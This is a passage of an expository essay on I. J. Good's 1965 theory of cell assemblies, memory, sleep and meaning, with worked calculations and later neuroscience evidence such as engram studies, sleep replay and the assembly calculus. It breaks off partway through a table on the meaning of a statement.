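The last six digits are enough to determine the next one if no run of six occurs twice in the stretch he has learned. For example, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 would always lead to 5. If the digits of pi behave like random ones, the first 500 have about an 88 per cent chance of containing no repeated run of six. At least one run of five would probably repeat.

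Good assumes that each digit's assembly has several subassemblies with different lifetimes, and that at least one of them becomes inactive at each beat of the recitation. The 6 has only just fired, so most of its subassemblies are still active. The 2 fired one beat earlier and has lost more of them, while the 4 has only its longest-lasting ones left. The surviving subassemblies therefore indicate which digits fired and in what order, and practice has strengthened the synapses from this set to the assembly for 5. If Aitken slows down moderately, enough subassemblies survive for him to continue the sequence. Good points out that the slowest speed he could manage would give some idea of how many subassemblies there are and how long they last.

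The six digits in Good's example are all different, as they are in only about 15 per cent of six-digit runs. When a digit occurs twice, its second firing revives all its subassemblies and hides the first firing. After 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, the surviving subassemblies leave a gap at the fourth digit, which could have been a 9 or a 7. This ambiguity is usually small, and traces of still earlier digits would help to resolve it. Good also thought it very likely that a prodigy has separate assemblies for pairs of digits, which would make hidden repeats rarer.

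The theory also explains why sequences are easier to recall forwards than backwards. The remains of each set of thoughts were present when the next thought fired, so they tend to trigger that thought rather than the one before.

### How much of the cortex a word occupies

Good followed the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had argued that any act of recall involves millions of neurons and that each neuron takes part in many memories. No single neuron is indispensable in such a distributed memory. The simplest design for a memory would instead give each word its own neuron, but a machine with a vocabulary of 30,000 words would then need about 900 million fibres to connect every word to every other in both directions, and Good thought that only a small fraction of the machine could be working at any moment.

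To estimate how many neurons a word uses, Good returned to the punched cards of his 1959 report. In a method called superimposed coding, each index term has its own set of holes, chosen at random, and a clerk punches a document's card with the holes for all its terms. For example, a card might have 300 positions, with 10 holes for each term and 20 terms for the document. Any one term leaves a given position unpunched with probability 29/30, so all 20 leave it unpunched with probability (29/30)²⁰, or about a half. The card matches a term it doesn't have only if all 10 of that term's positions are already punched, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. There are also plenty of codes, because 10 positions can be chosen from 300 in more than a billion billion ways.

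Good argued that the best cards have half their positions punched, because this allows the greatest variety of patterns. If each of m terms uses v of the N positions, then

$$\left(1-\frac{v}{N}\right)^m = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{v}{N} = 1 - 2^{-1/m}$$

Good set m at 20 because Twenty Questions is "a reasonably fair game", which suggests that about twenty clues are enough to identify most things. The fraction is then 0.034, or about 1/30. By analogy, a word would occupy a thirtieth of the cortex, or about 170 million neurons.

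Good admitted that this was not much better than a guess. Ten clues instead of twenty would double the fraction to 1/15. The analogy also fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. The best card has half its positions punched, but Good lets only one assembly dominate at a time and later assumes that a fifteenth of the cortex is active. More recently, *A review of cell assemblies* defines an assembly as a "relatively small" set of neurons.

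The only support Good could offer for his estimate was that the evidence didn't contradict it. Penfield and his colleagues had found that applying an electric current to a small area of the cortex could stop a patient recalling part of his vocabulary. Good replied that this need not mean words are stored in small areas, because stimulation at a special point could inhibit a large network.

### The strength of an association

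Good had treated recall as a statistical search, so he needed to explain how assemblies could carry out the calculation. He first suggested that the strength of the association from one assembly to another is their mutual information. If the recently active assemblies provide independent evidence about what should come next, the retrieval formula applies unchanged. The subassemblies left by each recent thought supply the mutual information, and the control region supplies the logarithm of the prior probability through the strength of its connection to each assembly. The assembly with the highest total fires next, and it is often the one a perfectly rational person would judge most probable. But the latest assemblies have more influence than they should, because more of their subassemblies are still active. Good therefore advised anyone trying to recall a name to hold the best clues in mind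 and not let weaker ones intervene.

He objected to this suggestion because the logarithm of a probability is negative, so the brain would have to add a constant to represent it by a positive strength. The natural logarithm of one in a million is about −13.8, so the constant might have to be 14. An error of 0.7, only 5 per cent of the constant, would then double or halve the probability.

Good therefore put forward an alternative from his own work on causation. If F is the firing of one assembly and E is the firing of another straight afterwards, the intrinsic tendency of F to cause E is

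$$K(E:F) = \log \frac{P(\text{not } E)}{P(\text{not } E \mid F)}$$

K measures how far F reduces the chance that the second assembly stays silent. When several causes act independently, their values of K add, because their probabilities of failure multiply and the logarithms of those probabilities therefore add. Good's example is a firing squad. Once the sergeant has given the order, two marksmen shoot independently, and the victim escapes only if both miss. If each misses 20 per cent of the time, the chance of escape is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

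The control region contributes −log[1 − P(E)], which makes the total

$$K(E:F) - \log[1-P(E)] = -\log[1-P(E \mid F)]$$

This total rises with P(E | F), so the most probable assembly still gets the strongest push.

Suppose the assembly for "sheep" has a 1 per cent chance of firing next when there are no clues, and "farmer" alone would raise this to 20 per cent. In natural logarithms, K for "farmer" is log(0.99/0.80), or 0.213, and the control region adds 0.010. If "dog" independently has the same effect, the total is 0.436, and the probability of "sheep" is about 35 per cent. Adding mutual information instead would give an impossible probability of 4. Positive values of K cannot raise a probability above 1.

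Good had a different reason for slightly preferring K. When a probability P is small, −log(1 − P) is positive and almost equal to P. In the example, it is 0.01005 for a probability of 0.01. The strength of the control region's connection to each assembly could therefore equal the assembly's prior probability, without the addition of a large constant. K is also zero when one assembly makes no difference to another, as a measure of causal strength should be.

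If no assembly gets a strong enough push, either a new assembly forms or the next thought has little to do with the last.

### Shared subassemblies as interactions

When clues overlap, the retrieval series corrects for them with interactions. Good proposed that the brain embodies these corrections in the subassemblies that several assemblies share. Let |A.B| be the total strength of the active subassemblies that A and B have in common. If B and C have just fired, they push A with a force of

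$$|A.B| + |A.C| - |A.B.C|$$

Suppose A shares 100 equally strong subassemblies with B and 80 with C, and 30 of them belong to all three. The force is then 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 units. The brain doesn't have to calculate this correction, because each shared subassembly contributes only once. With longer sequences of assemblies, the terms alternate in sign as they do in the retrieval series.

This works well for clues that overlap, but not for clues that are much stronger together than separately, such as "white" and "house" for a book on the American presidency. Their interaction is negative, but the strength of a set of shared subassemblies can't be less than zero. Good doesn't discuss this case, but his theory can accommodate it because a familiar phrase can have its own assembly. "White House" could therefore share subassemblies with "president" that neither word shares alone.

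Assemblies with no previous connection also overlap by chance. If each occupies a random thirtieth of the cortex, two of them share about a nine-hundredth of the cortex, and each further assembly divides the overlap common to all of them by thirty. When two assemblies fire in succession, the synapses among their shared neurons strengthen, and new subassemblies form there that record the association.

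| Assemblies that overlap | Neurons common to all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 185,000 |
| 4 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 206 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.2 |

Good calculated the limit as the logarithm of five billion to base 30, which is about 6.5. This is apparently why he says in his conclusions that the brain handles interactions up to "about the sixth or seventh order". The estimate seems too high, because seven neurons would hardly make a subassembly. If a subassembly needs at least 1,000 neurons, the limit is four assemblies. Good's appendix also calls an interaction among six things fifth-order, so even his own calculation doesn't quite reach the sixth order. The limit applies only to assemblies that began with no association, and related ones could share far more neurons.

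He didn't consider the limit a serious biological disadvantage, because statisticians who analyse experiments with many factors can usually ignore high-order interactions.

### How many inhibitory synapses a neuron can have

Good gives one example of how to make the theory quantitative. He assumes that neurons connect at random, that each has m inhibitory synapses and vastly more excitatory ones, and that a single inhibitory pulse outweighs any number of excitatory pulses. If a fraction b of the cortex is active, a neuron escapes inhibition only when all m of its inhibitory inputs are silent, which has probability (1 − b)ᵐ. The active fraction can't be larger than the fraction that escapes, so

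$$b < (1-b)^m, \qquad m < \frac{\log b}{\log(1-b)}$$

Good takes b, the active fraction, as 1/15, which would allow a thirtieth of the cortex for the active assembly and another thirtieth for leftover subassemblies. The formula then gives −2.708/−0.069, or about 39. The online transcription of the paper has 52, which would require b to be about 1/18. Either Good made a mistake or the transcription is wrong, as it is for some other numbers.

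Good's next step works with either figure. The cortex has about 2³² neurons, so a single cell could produce them all in about 32 rounds of division. He suggests that each neuron may gain one inhibitory synapse per generation, 31 in all, which is safely below the limit. With 31 synapses, the formula would allow about 8 per cent of the cortex to be active, a little more than he assumed. He adds that nearby neurons would then tend to inhibit each other more than distant ones, as Milner's theory required.

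In 1959 Good had used the same coincidence to explain the number of a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. He noticed that 32 was about right and suggested that one dendrite might form at each division. Because the number fits two unrelated features so easily, it is poor evidence for either explanation. Good called the later example very much more speculative than the rest of the theory.

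### Learning and forgetting

In Good's learning rule, the strength of a synapse can take only a limited number of fixed values. When a synapse helps make a neuron fire, its strength has a small probability of moving up one step. When the synapse goes unused for some time, its strength has a small probability of moving down one step. A strong synapse is less likely than a weak one to move up after use, and more likely to move down when idle.

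The downward steps deal with a problem that Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the Perceptron, had raised about another theory of learning. If experience permanently made neurons easier to fire, all of them would eventually become as easy to fire as possible. Good saw that synapses could likewise all reach their maximum strength, which he said would be disastrous.

Small probabilities stop the network from changing too quickly. If an assembly has 170 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and a thirtieth of those synapses connect to other neurons in the assembly, it has more than five billion internal synapses. If each of these had a one in a thousand chance of moving up a step, a single firing would strengthen over five million of them. That could be enough to record the event, yet 99.9 per cent would stay as they were. If every synapse moved up a step at each firing, a synapse with ten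 steps would reach its maximum after ten firings, or about five seconds. Fixed steps also help preserve memories for a long time, because a strength that can change only by a whole step doesn't drift.

Good thought that the rule explained how memories deteriorate. Even when someone often recalls an event, a few of the synapses involved weaken, and some weak subassemblies become detached. The remaining memory may be "deeply etched", but it loses detail and becomes stereotyped, along with any embellishments the person has added. Good suggested that people recognise a real memory by its strong connections to the assemblies for sensation and movement. As those connections weaken, memories, such as those from childhood, come to resemble fiction.

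He also guessed that people judge the age of a memory with roughly constant percentage accuracy. Someone who can just tell a five-day-old memory from a six-day-old one should be able to tell fifty days from sixty, but not fifty from fifty-one. He noted that psychologists could test this. An ultraintelligent machine would avoid this imprecision by keeping a dated film of everything that happened to it.

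Good compared human memory with a computer's storage, which has several levels because a very large memory with instant access would cost too much. He proposed five levels for people:

| Level | Duration | Physical form |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | About half a second | The active assembly |
| Very short-term memory | Half a second to 10 seconds, sometimes minutes | Active subassemblies |
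| Short-term memory | From 10 seconds or 10 minutes to about a day | Primed neurons |
| Medium-term memory | A day to a month under the age of 30, or to a week over 50 | Synaptic strengths, with little loss |
| Long-term memory | A month to a hundred years | Synaptic strengths, with more loss of detail |

The third level is the weakest part of the scheme. Milner had assumed that priming fades after a few seconds, but Good needs it to last up to a day. He had suggested elsewhere that the rate of fading might vary greatly from neuron to neuron, without saying what would keep a neuron close to firing for so long. The last two levels also use the same mechanism, so they differ only in how far a memory has decayed.

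### Sleep, dreams and inspiration

In Good's account, the control region drives almost all activity in the cortex during dreamless sleep. It excites the cortex when activity is low and restrains it when activity is high, so total activity rises and falls in a regular wave. Since an assembly lasts about half a second, he expected each wave to last about as long. He identified these waves with the delta rhythm, the slow electrical rhythm of sleep. To explain the faster alpha rhythm, which appears when a person's eyes are closed, he suggested that visual assemblies are smaller and last only a fifth of a second. That would produce five waves a second, the figure Good gives for alpha. The usual figure is 8 to 13 waves a second, so these assemblies would have to last only about a tenth of a second.

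Sleepy people tend to have the same thought over and over. Good suggested that this happens because too little else is going on in the cortex to disperse the subassemblies a thought leaves behind. Once the thought's assembly has recovered from fatigue, the subassemblies set it off again.

Good thought that during dreams the cortex may not have enough energy to sustain many complete assemblies. Subassemblies are then much less inhibited than usual, and more of them are active at once, in less logical combinations. This would explain the rapid imagery and non sequiturs of dreams. The subassemblies are also less strongly active than in waking life, so dreams are easy to forget on waking.

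Good also used activity below the level of consciousness to explain inspiration. He took the active assembly to be the conscious thought, and suggested that subassemblies correspond to unconscious thoughts and to preconscious ones, which are just outside awareness. An active assembly also slightly excites the assemblies closely associated with it, and these excite their own associates a little. When someone thinks about buses, ferries and trams, a clump of assemblies therefore becomes slightly active, although only one of them fires at a time. Their combined activity gradually makes it more likely that a new assembly will form to represent the clump, perhaps the one for "vehicle". The person is not conscious of this process until the new assembly fires, so the idea seems to arrive in a flash. Good wrote that one of a designer's most vital problems was to make sure that an artificial network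 would form abstractions in this way.

Sleep might help with this work. When a person is awake, each active assembly inhibits half-formed subassemblies. In sleep these would have time to organise themselves, while the brain replayed the day's most interesting sequences and looked for clumps in them. Good thought this fitted the advice to "sleep on a problem". It is harder to reconcile with his account of dreams, in which activity during sleep is too weak to leave much of a record. The two are compatible if weak activity can strengthen a small, dense group of neurons without preserving a whole sequence of thoughts, but he doesn't make that argument. He suspected that an ultraintelligent machine would also benefit from periods of comparative rest, though its owners shouldn't switch it off.

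## How the brain theory has fared

Good expected theory and experiment to improve, prove or disprove his account of the brain, and warned that the experiments would be laborious. In 1965 nobody could record more than a few neurons at once or make a chosen set of them fire. Neuroscientists can now do both, mostly in mice and rats. Several of the mechanisms he proposed have held up better than his numbers.

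### Cell assemblies

If assemblies exist, switching on the right neurons should bring back a memory. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*. They used mice whose recently active neurons make a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light can make the same neurons fire later. A drug stops neurons from making the protein, and the researchers withdrew it only around the experience whose neurons they wanted to label. An optical fibre carried the light to the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which is vital for forming memories.

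The mice first got used to one box, with the light going on and off. They then received electric shocks in a second box while the drug was absent. Back in the first box, the 12 mice froze about 15 per cent of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off. Freezing with the light on rose to about 25 per cent when the researchers shortened the labelling period, which tagged fewer irrelevant neurons, and to about 35 per cent when they lit both sides of the brain. Mice that return to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60 per cent of the time.

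The light itself wasn't frightening, because it had no such effect on mice that had explored the second box without being shocked. It also had no such effect when the labelled neurons were those active in a third, harmless box and the mice had been shocked elsewhere. Two boxes activated sets of neurons that overlapped only as much as chance would predict.

Later experiments strengthened the case. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists one in which suppressing the labelled neurons weakened the fear, and another in which activating them gave mice a false memory. Good's theory also requires that part of an assembly be able to set off the rest. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports evidence for this from the visual cortex of four mice. The researchers used holographic light to activate neurons that respond to illusory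 contours, which are edges an animal perceives that aren't physically there, causing the surrounding network to complete the pattern.

Good thought that two assemblies become associated largely by sharing parts. *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons* (Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues, 2020) discusses recordings from patients that fit this. A neuron that responded to a familiar place, such as the Pyramids, began to respond to a familiar person too after the patient saw a picture of the two together. The simplest explanation is that some neurons joined both assemblies, and the recordings suggest an overlap of about 8 to 10 per cent.

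There is good evidence that assemblies exist, but the light experiments don't show exactly what a memory consists of. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, found that labelled and unlabelled neurons in the mouse hippocampus both adjusted their firing under the light, while pairs of neurons kept their usual relationships. The network produced its own pattern instead of the one the light imposed. Activating a set of neurons can therefore trigger a memory even if their firing together is not the memory itself.

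Evidence for subassemblies is much thinner, and Good's ten-second ones remain untested. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* describes one group of hippocampal neurons that was active when mice received a shock and another that was active when they froze. Activating either group with light brought back the fear, but the fear outlasted the light only with the "freezing" neurons. That resembles a part of an assembly that keeps reverberating, although the experiment didn't test whether denser connections were the cause. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks offered a rival explanation, closer to Milner's primed neurons. They showed in a model that synapses can hold a short-term memory by staying temporarily stronger after use, with little or no continued firing.

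### How much of the cortex a word uses

Good's estimate of a thirtieth of the cortex for each word is probably much too high. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from the energy neurons use to fire that perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of cortical neurons can be substantially active at once, whereas Good had assumed almost 7 per cent. Good did not account for this energy in his comparison with punched cards, since a hole uses none.

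Recordings from people also suggest a smaller figure. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, seem to respond to only one person or place. *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* notes that each of these neurons may respond to between 50 and 150 things. If a person knows 30,000 such things, the number of words in Good's vocabulary, each thing would involve between one neuron in 600 and one in 200. On Good's estimate, each neuron would respond to 1,000 of them.

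Good's figure of a thirtieth, or 3.3 per cent, does match one measurement. Liu and colleagues cite 2 to 4 per cent as the share of dentate gyrus neurons that become active in a given place. The match is probably a coincidence, because the measurement concerns a place rather than a word, and a small structure rather than the whole cortex. Li, Liu and Tsien (2016) still listed the size of an assembly as an open question in *Theory of Connectivity*.

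The broader idea that memory is distributed has held up. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports traces of one fear memory in several regions of the mouse brain. Some neurons respond to 50 or more things, which suggests that each neuron takes part in many memories.

### Synapses that change in steps

Experiments on the hippocampus partly support Good's proposal that synaptic strengths change in steps. In 1998 Carl Petersen and colleagues stimulated what were probably single connections in slices of hippocampus and found that each strengthened all at once or not at all. In 2005 Daniel O'Connor, Gayle Wittenberg and Samuel Wang found that about three quarters of the synapses started out weak, and that strengths jumped both up and down, each time in less than a minute. The smooth learning curves in earlier experiments could therefore be averages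 over many synapses that jumped at different times.

Two steps may be too few. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus under an electron microscope and estimated that they came in at least 26 distinguishable sizes. But distinguishable sizes needn't be fixed steps, just as we can measure people's heights to the nearest centimetre even though height varies continuously. Good also thought fixed steps would prevent drift, but the small spines that carry most excitatory synapses keep changing size even when experimenters block neural activity.

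The physicists Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi gave Good's reason for small probabilities a mathematical basis in 1994. They showed that a network whose synapses have only a few possible strengths forgets very quickly if every experience changes them all. In the simplest case, with two strengths, N synapses and a probability q that each takes the value a new memory calls for, the strength of a memory relative to the background noise after t later memories is about

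$$q\sqrt{N}\,(1-q)^t$$

On Good's figures, one assembly contains roughly five billion synapses. If q is a half, a memory's signal starts at 35,000 times the noise but sinks below it after about 15 later memories. If q is one in a thousand, the signal starts at only 71 times the noise but lasts for about 4,300 later memories. Good had reached the same conclusion without the formula. It is harder to establish whether real synapses change by chance, because an unmeasured cause would look the same.

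### Replay during sleep

Good's suggestion that the sleeping brain replays the day's sequences is the most successful of his guesses. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from many place cells at once in the hippocampuses of three rats. Each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells that had fired together while the rats explored were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterward than in the sleep before. Two years later William Skaggs and McNaughton found that place cells tended to fire during sleep in the same order as they had during the day.

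Researchers interrupted replay to test whether it is useful. Much of it happens during ripples, very brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats to remember which three arms of an eight-armed maze held food. While the rats rested and slept after training, the researchers disrupted each ripple with an electrical pulse. These rats learned more slowly than others that received the pulses outside ripples.

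Björn Rasch and colleagues (2007) found related evidence in people. They had volunteers learn the positions of pairs of cards while smelling roses. Those who smelled roses again during deep sleep later remembered about 97 per cent of what they had learned, compared with 86 per cent without the smell.

Good also said that the brain replays whatever was most interesting. In 2024 Wannan Yang and colleagues found that sleeping mice mainly replayed the parts of their day that had coincided with ripples while they were awake. Those ripples often came just after a reward, which is a reasonable stand-in for what interests a mouse.

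Good's further idea, that the brain searches the day's memories for new groupings during sleep, is less well supported. In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues reported that 59 per cent of people who slept between two sessions of a number puzzle found its hidden shortcut, compared with 23 per cent of those who stayed awake. Later studies of sleep and problem-solving have given mixed results.

### Control from deep in the brain

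*The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia* describes Penfield's centrencephalic system as a two-way pathway between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Penfield thought this system united memory, perception and action in consciousness. The idea still has defenders, and *Penfield's Prediction* presents a modern theory of synchronised brain circuits as an elaboration of it.

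Deep brain regions help control wakefulness, as Good supposed. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues roused anaesthetised macaques by electrically stimulating a small part of the thalamus.

Good was mostly wrong that the deep region also keeps an assembly from spreading by inhibiting the rest of the cortex. Most inhibition in the cortex comes from its own neurons, which act mainly on nearby cells. Milner was closer on this point. Good also attributed the slow waves of sleep to feedback between the cortex and the deep region. In 2000, Maria Sanchez-Vives and David McCormick recorded a similar slow rhythm in slices of ferret cortex that were no longer connected to anything deeper. The cortex can therefore produce the rhythm alone, although the thalamus influences it in an intact brain.

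### The assembly calculus

Local inhibition is the basis of the assembly calculus, a mathematical model that Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced in 2020. It divides the brain into areas, each with n neurons connected at random, and runs in discrete steps. At each step, only the k neurons with the strongest input in each area fire. A typical simulation has ten million neurons in an area, of which 10,000 fire at each step.

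This cap serves the same purpose as Good's feedback, because it keeps activity in an area from spreading beyond k neurons. But it applies to each area separately, so several assemblies can be fully active at once, whereas Good let only one dominate the cortex.

An assembly forms when a set of neurons in one area fires repeatedly into another. At the first step, the 10,000 neurons in the second area with the strongest input fire. At the next step, they add their own signals to those from the first area, which replaces about half of the 10,000 neurons that fire. Each time a neuron fires just after one that connects to it, the synapse between them strengthens by a tenth. After about ten steps, the set of neurons that fire becomes stable, and the assembly in the first area can then activate the one in the second. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability. In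 their simulations, activating 40 per cent of a well-trained assembly reactivated nearly all of it.

A synapse that strengthened by 10% a hundred times would become almost 14,000 times as strong. The model therefore assumes a slower process that scales down the synapses onto each neuron, much as the downward steps in Good's theory kept its synapses from all reaching maximum strength.

Good wanted theorems about assemblies and experiments on large artificial networks, and the model has produced both. A simulated area of ten million neurons would have about 100 billion internal synapses, but the program creates each one only when the simulation needs it. This cuts the work roughly a thousandfold and lets the simulation run on a laptop.

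Small assemblies also make associations easier to detect. Two unrelated assemblies of 10,000 neurons in such an area share about ten by chance, while associated ones might share 800 to 1,000. On Good's figure of a thirtieth, unrelated assemblies would share 3.3 per cent of their neurons by chance, so an overlap of 8 to 10 per cent would stand out far less.

Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the calculus can carry out any computation that needs no more than roughly n/k bits of memory, or about 1,000 bits with the values above. They admit that some of its control commands, such as reading which assembly has just fired, lack the biological support that its other operations have.

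Researchers have since applied the model to more specific tasks. *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) used it to sort inputs into categories, and *A Biologically Plausible Parser* (2021) used it to work out the grammar of sentences. The parser started with an assembly for every word, and its designers had built each word's grammatical role into the connections.

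Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, removed that head start. They presented the system with two-word sentences such as "dog jumps", together with activity standing for the sight of a dog and the act of jumping, without indicating which word was the noun. Because "dog" always came with the sight of a dog, while the action changed with the verb, the word formed a stable assembly in the area linked to vision but not in the area linked to movement. After "dog" had appeared with seven verbs, its neurons were 100 per cent stable from one firing to the next in the visual area and 30 per cent stable in the movement area.

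The system needed about ten sentences per word. In a second experiment it learned word order and produced sentences it had not been given. It handled only concrete nouns and action verbs, and the researchers supplied the sound of each word ready-made. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) applies the calculus to speech itself, dividing it into segments and classifying the sounds.

Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou also report that the model has difficulty maintaining sequences longer than 20 to 40 assemblies. Good had put the human attention span at about 20 and called a span of roughly that size essential for intelligence. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the model's limit changes with its settings. The proofs and simulations show that simple random networks could do these things, but not whether the brain does them this way.

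### Good's place in the literature

Neuroscientists seem to have reached these ideas without Good. Papadimitriou and colleagues trace assemblies to Hebb and name Leslie Valiant's 1994 book *Circuits of the Mind* as an important inspiration. None of their 42 references is to Good. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* includes Günther Palm, Gerald Edelman and Eugene Izhikevich in its examples of authors who developed Hebb's idea, but not Good. His name would probably appear in these two lists if his version had become part of the tradition, though other papers may cite him.

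The closest later match to Good's central control came in 1978, when the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg proposed that the brain raises and lowers the firing thresholds of cortical neurons according to their total activity. Palm then developed this "threshold control" mathematically. Good had described much the same feedback thirteen years earlier, in a computing annual that few neuroscientists were likely to read.

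## The theory of meaning

Good revised Hebb's theory partly to work out what a meaning physically is. In 1959 he recalled that the word "meaning" had greatly fascinated him at age three. By 1965 the question was also practical, because he thought the machine was unlikely to use language well if its designers ignored meaning. A program could translate up to a point by looking up words, parsing sentences and using statistics to choose between an ambiguous word's senses, but he expected perfect translation to need more than these methods.

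Good says he is looking for the physical embodiment of meaning and isn't trying to define it. Earlier writers had drawn a triangle linking a thought, a word and a thing. Good adds a fourth corner for the word's physical trace in the brain, which he thinks is usually a cell assembly.

### Equivalent statements, canonical languages and behaviour

On one view, the meaning of a statement is the class of all statements equivalent to it. The meaning of "Anne owns the dog" would be a class that also contains "The dog belongs to Anne" and "Anne is the dog's owner". Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell had similarly defined the number three as the class of all classes with three members. A machine without eyes or hands could use this representation, since it only involves turning sentences into other sentences.

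Good objected that such classes would be far too unwieldy for a machine and would share some logical difficulties with the definition of three. He also pointed out that equivalence in ordinary language is rarely transitive. "Slim" can stand in for "thin", "thin" for "skinny" and "skinny" for "scrawny", but "slim" can't stand in for "scrawny", because "scrawny" is unflattering.

The idea can still work in a narrow field. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) takes a language model's probabilities for whole phrases, such as "urgent review" and "routine follow-up", and groups the phrases by meaning. Someone must first specify which phrases mean the same thing, which is easy for a short list but infeasible for a whole language.

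A single representative of each class of equivalent statements would be easier to handle than the whole class. Designers would need a "canonical language" in which every statement reduces to one standard form, so that a machine could check whether two statements were equivalent by comparing their forms. Good thought this would nearly achieve perfect translation of technical literature. But he suspected that designing the language might be logically impossible, or that "it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!"

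His suspicion was right if "equivalent" means logically equivalent. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether it is a logical truth. A procedure for finding standard forms could decide this, because all logical truths are equivalent and would share one form. A canonical language for a looser kind of equivalence, such as ordinary paraphrase, remains possible.

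Behaviourists identified a statement's meaning with its effects on what people do. Good thought this would help in teaching the machine, but its designers would also have to decide what happened inside it. In 1959 he had described one of the best breaststroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent boy who could not put into words what he did. Good thought the difference in people between understanding and merely behaving correctly was mainly the ability to verbalise. He defined understanding in an automaton as adequate coding or classification of what it senses.

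### Wisdom's cow

Good took his account of words from the Cambridge philosopher John Wisdom, who had said that an animal counts as a cow when it has enough of a cow's usual features, though it may not need any particular one. Wisdom had attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's classes in the 1930s, and Wittgenstein made a similar point about games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing one feature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Wisdom (1904-1993)*, Wisdom also discussed whether a zebra without stripes is still a zebra. He held that philosophical doubts of this kind call for a decision rather than more information.

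Good turned the idea into a formula. An object belongs to a class C, such as the class of cows, if

$$f(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_m) > 0$$

where each p is the probability that the object has one of m qualities. He leaves the function f open. Suppose four legs, horns, giving milk and chewing the cud count for 1 point each, while mooing and having a cow's shape count for 2 each, and f is the total minus 5. A complete cow scores 8 points and remains a cow without any one of these qualities. A hornless cow that has lost a leg still has 6 points. A goat has only 4, since it neither moos nor has the right shape. If fog leaves the shape in doubt, with a probability of a half, the shape adds 1 point instead of 2. The choice of 5 as the threshold is the kind of decision Wisdom had in mind.

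Each quality depends on further qualities in the same way, and the dependence can be circular. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four things that look like legs, but each of them is more likely to be a leg if it's attached to something that looks like a cow. Good regarded this circularity as typical. He suggested that an assembly in the brain can strengthen some of the weak subassemblies that helped to set it off.

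Good admitted that he had deliberately blurred the difference between defining a cow and recognising one. The difference matters because a disguised goat might look and sound like a cow. He dealt with this by distinguishing logical probabilities, which depend only on the evidence, from an observer's subjective ones. His proposal that belonging to a class depends on a score has held up well as an account of how people use words. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, which fits this account.

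### The statistical dictionary

The cow formula links a word to qualities. Good also imagined a dictionary that would link words to objects with two tables. One would give P(word | object), the probability that a speaker will use the word for an object. The other would give P(object | word), the probability that a speaker who uses the word means that object. Labels such as "rare" and "archaic" in ordinary dictionaries give some indication of the first probability.

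Suppose a sample of English uses "bat" 70 times for a piece of sports equipment and 30 times for the animal, and calls the animal a "pipistrelle" 10 times. The probability that the animal is called a "bat", which a speaker needs, is 30/40, or 75 per cent, but the probability that "bat" means the animal, which a listener needs, is only 30/100, or 30 per cent.

Good proposed that the dictionary's compiler could read texts, understand them and count which word stood for which object. This method requires a compiler who already understands the language, so it can't explain how understanding begins. Good thought a child first treats a word as one more property of an object, like its smell, and learns by "implicit statistical inference" that saying the word makes events involving the object more likely. He was more impressed by the baby's earlier success in becoming familiar with objects and sounds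 than by anything that comes later. He inferred that most of the struggle in building an ultraintelligent machine would be building one with the intelligence of an ape.

A machine can now learn something like both tables without anyone compiling them. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a neural network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which take the place of Good's objects. CLIP learned to match each picture in a batch to its caption and each caption to its picture.

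### Meaning as a change in the next thought

Good returned to the brain theory to explain the meaning of whole statements. He was mainly interested in subjective meaning, what a statement means to a particular person or machine on a particular occasion. He suggested interpreting this meaning as the statement's tendencies to set off each possible sequence of assemblies at every future time. When somebody recalls the statement, the physical form of its meaning would be a class of subassemblies, the small groups of neurons that stay active after a thought ends.

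His formula covers only the next thought. Let R be the recent sequence of assemblies, G the person's "psychological set" or frame of mind, S the statement, and A an assembly that may fire next. The meaning of S is then the set of values, for every A, R and G, of

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid R, G, S)}{P(A \mid R, G, \text{not } S)} \qquad (7.1)$$

The numerator is the probability of the thought when someone has told the person S and the person has no reason to doubt it. The denominator is the probability when someone has told the person that S is false. Good contrasts this with the statement's "effectiveness", which compares being told S with being told nothing:

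$$\log \frac{P(A \mid R, G, S)}{P(A \mid R, G)} \qquad (7.2)$$

Suppose a man on his way home late at night hears that the last bus has gone. The table gives the probabilities of three thoughts he might have next and the values of the two formulas in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm).

| Next thought | Told it has gone | Told it hasn't | Told nothing | Meaning (7.1) | Effectiveness (7.2) |
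|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a taxi | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.8 |
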